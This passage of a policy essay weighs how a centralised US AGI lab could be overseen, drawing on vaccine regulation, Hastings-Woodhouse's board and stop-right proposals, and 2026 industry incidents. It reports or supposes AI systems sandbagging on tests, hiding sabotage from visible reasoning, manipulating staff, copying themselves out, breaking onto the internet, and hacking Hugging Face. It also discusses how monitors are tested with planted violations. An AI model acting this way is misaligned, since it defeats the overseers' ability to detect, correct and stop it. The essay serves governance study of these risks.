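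The lab would also lack an agreed endpoint. A vaccine trial counts people who fall ill, but the worst harm from an advanced AI system, losing control of it, has never happened and mustn't happen in a test. Developers therefore test for dangerous abilities and smaller kinds of misbehaviour. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system does something dangerous in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, they would need about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only if the system behaves at work as it does in tests. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that it may not, because a system that recognises a test can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In 1955 the government could have found the live polio virus in Cutter's vaccine by testing more of it, but more tests of the same kind won't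 expose an AI system that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Cutter recalled its vaccine within hours of the surgeon general's request. An AI system may do harm before there is anything to recall, for example by copying itself to outside computers during training, and anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can keep them for good. So a review just before public release would come too late. But a lab can record everything its system does and switch it off faster than a health agency can clear pharmacy shelves. OpenAI has built a central control that stops further output from its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, though somebody still has to notice the problem and be willing to give the order.

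### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer has to make the argument, much as drug companies have had to prove since 1962 that their drugs work, so missing evidence counts against the system. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors and expects designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that from the failure records of pumps, valves and power supplies, but nobody has comparable records for the inside of an AI system.

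Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, has started similar work at OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims it is checking: that training did not reward a model for working against its developers, that hard testing does not provoke the model into doing so, that it has not tried to during use inside the company, and that its reasoning would reveal it if it did. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would work against its developers despite passing the first three checks, and a 20 per cent chance that its reasoning would not reveal this. If the two are unrelated, the chance of hidden sabotage is 2 per cent. But a model capable enough to pass every test while planning sabotage may also be capable enough to keep the plan out of its visible reasoning, so the chance would be closer to 10 per cent.

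Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, but she thinks the lab should keep the requirement and expect to pause. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of the most advanced training runs that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings complications that are hard to foresee.

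A public lab would probably be weakest at saying when its standard will be met. Vaccine makers could satisfy the FDA's rule by waiting two months. If no particular amount of waiting will produce a good enough safety case, whoever refuses the president can't tell him when the answer will change, and he will soon ask for a criterion that the lab can meet.

### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance for a report she wrote during a research fellowship. She asks what would make a centralised US project to develop AGI less dangerous, and takes no position on whether the United States should pursue one.

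She starts with thresholds. Technical teams would report to the lab's leaders at regular intervals (say every quarter), whenever a model showed an ability on a list written beforehand, and each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set multiple. On her figures, OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold one. A hundredfold increase would therefore lead to six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. A higher set of thresholds would halt development until the lab had found adequate safeguards. She wants to base these on tests for abilities that could cause mass harm, such as guiding an amateur through making and using a biological weapon. If the science of testing can't mature in time, she would treat that as a reason to pause.

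A president in a hurry could have the lab's safety thresholds rewritten, or accept an argument that the new model is a special case, as the FDA did with fruit-flavoured vapes. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single government project would keep its thresholds more easily than companies do, because no domestic competitor could undercut it. That seems too hopeful for a project that exists to beat a foreign one, and she acknowledges that fear of being overtaken might lead the lab to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. Writing the thresholds into an act of Congress would help, because if they were only lab policy, the Pentagon's "Barrier Removal Board" could review them and might remove them within a month.

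The main check in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal is a civilian board of technical experts, to which Congress would give binding authority. The lab's teams would present a safety case to the board before training a large model, before the second stage of training, before using the model inside the lab, and each time they wanted to give it more access to data or computers. Each step would need approval from a supermajority of the board. The proposal borrows from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, all nuclear safety experts confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. The Department of Energy must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them, so the proposed board's binding authority would be closer to that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

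She doesn't specify the size of the supermajority, but it matters a good deal. If five members judge independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of accepting a dangerous model's safety case, a three-vote majority wrongly approves the model about 16 per cent of the time and a four-vote rule about 3 per cent. The stricter rule also delays more safe models. If each member has an 80 per cent chance of accepting a safe model's case, the four-vote rule blocks the model 26 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a simple majority.

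If the president replaces two members with people who always vote yes, the four-vote rule lets the dangerous model through about 22 per cent of the time, more often than a simple majority did with the original members. After the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on dismissals, he could probably do this whatever the statute said about terms of office. He could also bypass the board by calling a use strategic, because Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board's authority to technical safety as far as possible and admits there is no clear line between technical and strategic questions.

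Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run. The order would go through a designated colleague who had no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to manipulate people. The person who stopped the run would have to justify it to the audit and risk teams, perhaps within the hour. A credible concern would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. Toyota similarly lets any worker stop a production line. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power, and offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and the audit or risk team must answer quickly. The lab could tolerate some false alarms. If each of 1,000 people wrongly stopped the run for an hour once every two years, it would lose about 6 per cent of its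 training time.

A president could undermine this right to stop the work without abolishing it, because managers could make people afraid to use it, just as fear of retaliation kept some health agency employees from reporting political interference. OpenAI's staff did speak up, but the company ignored their worries about cybersecurity months before its agents hacked into Hugging Face, and executives had asked for faster testing, according to a New York Times report that Duball summarises in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A right to stop the work might have made those employees harder to ignore.

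For slower disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy the NRC's procedure for "differing professional opinions". A panel of three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews the objection and must resolve it, and the dissenter can appeal. In her version, a surrogate could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous. American law may not protect dissenters well. Contractors who blow the whistle have to report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to show when experts dispute the risk, so she suggests that a reasonable belief should be enough. The president could ignore the panel or withdraw the dissenter's security clearance, which anyone working on a secret project needs. The procedure would still leave a written record, which would make overruling the dissenter harder to defend.

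The president would also have the power to order an immediate halt. The order would have to go through the same designated person inside the lab, because the data centre would have no outside connection. This power is useful if a diplomatic crisis makes the president want to stop, but a president who wants to go faster will not use it.

Two of her less prominent proposals might do more to counter the pressure to race. One is a team whose only job would be to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, giving the president the kind of figure Ford never had on swine flu. The other is a separate office, with no part in building AGI, that would track China's progress so that nobody with an interest in going faster could exaggerate its lead. Both groups would still report to people the president chooses.

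### An Operation Warp Speed for AI

In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, prefers a looser arrangement than a new Manhattan Project, which he thinks is infeasible because the best researchers work for a few companies. He wants the government to pursue "AIR-10", an AI researcher that would compress ten years of progress in AI into one. The government would define AIR-10, set the benchmarks and tests, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate computing power and protect the work from spies. He is certain that these measures would produce AIR-10 within a year.

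Laye's proposal keeps Warp Speed's partnership with private companies, public funding and coordination of scarce supplies. Its common benchmarks would resemble the shared protocols for the vaccine trials, but they would test whether a system is powerful enough to count as AIR-10. Laye proposes no equivalent of the FDA, which judged Warp Speed's vaccines from outside the programme.

At-risk manufacturing also works less well for AI, because a newly trained system, unlike a vaccine in a warehouse, can do harm inside the lab that made it. The government could safely build the data centre for the next training run while a board was still examining the last model, and the lab could use the machines for safety research if the board refused approval. Training the next model early would carry the risk of harm inside the lab.

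The lab's success would also make review harder. If AI made research ten times as fast, a two-month review would delay what used to be 20 months of progress, and the lab's leaders would notice every week of delay. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that a thirtyfold speed-up could require 30 times as many hours of human oversight. She wants a fixed limit on how much AI may accelerate the lab's own work.

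### Pauses and promises in 2026

The companies tested some of these ideas in 2026. Anthropic had published a policy that, by its own account, implied pausing if its models' abilities outran its evidence that they were safe. In February it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A decent argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But Anthropic was free to rewrite the rule it had to obey. Later in the year it delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and said that this was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

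On 20 September, a model OpenAI was training got through a badly configured part of the company's network and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家 reports that in response OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. That month it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within the limits of its instructions. OpenAI resumed training after cutting the models off from the internet, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after shelving its predecessor (Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)).

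This is the best evidence so far that a developer in a race can stop without an outside order, and OpenAI did it while raising money and competing hard with Anthropic. Outsiders can also understand the change it made before restarting. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when the repair was good enough. Its 2025 safety policy, *Preparedness Framework v2*, lets company leaders reject the internal safety group's advice, with oversight from a board committee. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI introduced one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. These reviews resemble Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints but lack the binding vote.

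On 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House that called for internal controls and independent assessment. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it, and President Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They made these promises to the administration's AI task force, apparently the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October. The force reports to Trump, who gave it the job of ensuring that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026)). Congress ended a similar arrangement in 1974, when it created the NRC and moved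 nuclear safety out of the agency that promoted nuclear power.

A company that hires its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors, though her own firm sells AI assessments. In November OpenAI gave four respectable research organisations, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to unreleased models, training data and staff (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). thezvi calls them good picks but says they got less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. None of the four can block a release, so they are closer to the independent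 monitors of a vaccine trial than to the FDA.

A public lab would probably get even less scrutiny than a private one. California sued OpenAI in November over what it describes as 80 incidents of lost control, but a state would find it much harder to sue a federal laboratory.

### A two-month rule for AI

An AI version of the FDA's two-month rule would need a number that the lab knows in advance and outsiders can check. At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the proposal would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 16 means the model's average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely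 next pieces of text.

The figure depends on how the developer divides the text. If another lab uses pieces half as long, a model with the same skill has a perplexity of 4. Labs could agree on one text and one way of dividing it, but InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that comparing labs is difficult and that the measure misses the gains models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so nobody outside can verify them. Perplexity also measures ability, not safety, so it could at best determine when a rule starts to apply.

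OpenAI suggests that the rule focus first on whether people can monitor what the model is doing. A public lab might, for example, bar a model above the agreed level from helping to build its successor until it has worked in a sealed environment for 60 days with no detected attempt to break out, and its monitors have caught all 59 violations planted by outside testers. That result would give 95 per cent confidence that the monitors catch at least 95 per cent of violations like the planted ones. Such a rule would rely less on the model's good behaviour in tests, and a reporter could understand it.

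The 60-day rule is still much shakier than the FDA's. The FDA based its two months on side-effect records, which have no equivalent in AI, and a model that misbehaves only when it detects an opportunity has no typical delay. Real violations may be subtler than planted ones, and OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Developers also change their models constantly. If every change restarted the 60 days, no model would ever finish. If no change did, the lab could end up using a different model from the one it had tested, which is roughly how the Salk vaccine went wrong. The incident of 20 September would have counted as a breakout, and a lab with many such incidents would soon come under pressure to define "breakout" more narrowly.

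Secrecy would also make the 60-day period harder for outsiders to check. In 2020 anyone could count the weeks since Pfizer's volunteers had their second dose, but in a secret lab only the staff and the board would know when the 60 days began. Congress could require the lab to publish the rule, the starting date and the board's vote, without technical details, though even the dates would help a rival judge the lab's progress.

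The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposals for regulation in June and concluded that policymakers would still have to work out most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessment institutions.

The rule would also be easier to keep if it gave the lab other work to do while it waited. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, suggests setting thresholds now for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If a company crosses one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Under a rule like that, a president would have to defend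 using the chips for something else for 60 days, which is easier to explain on television than leaving them idle.
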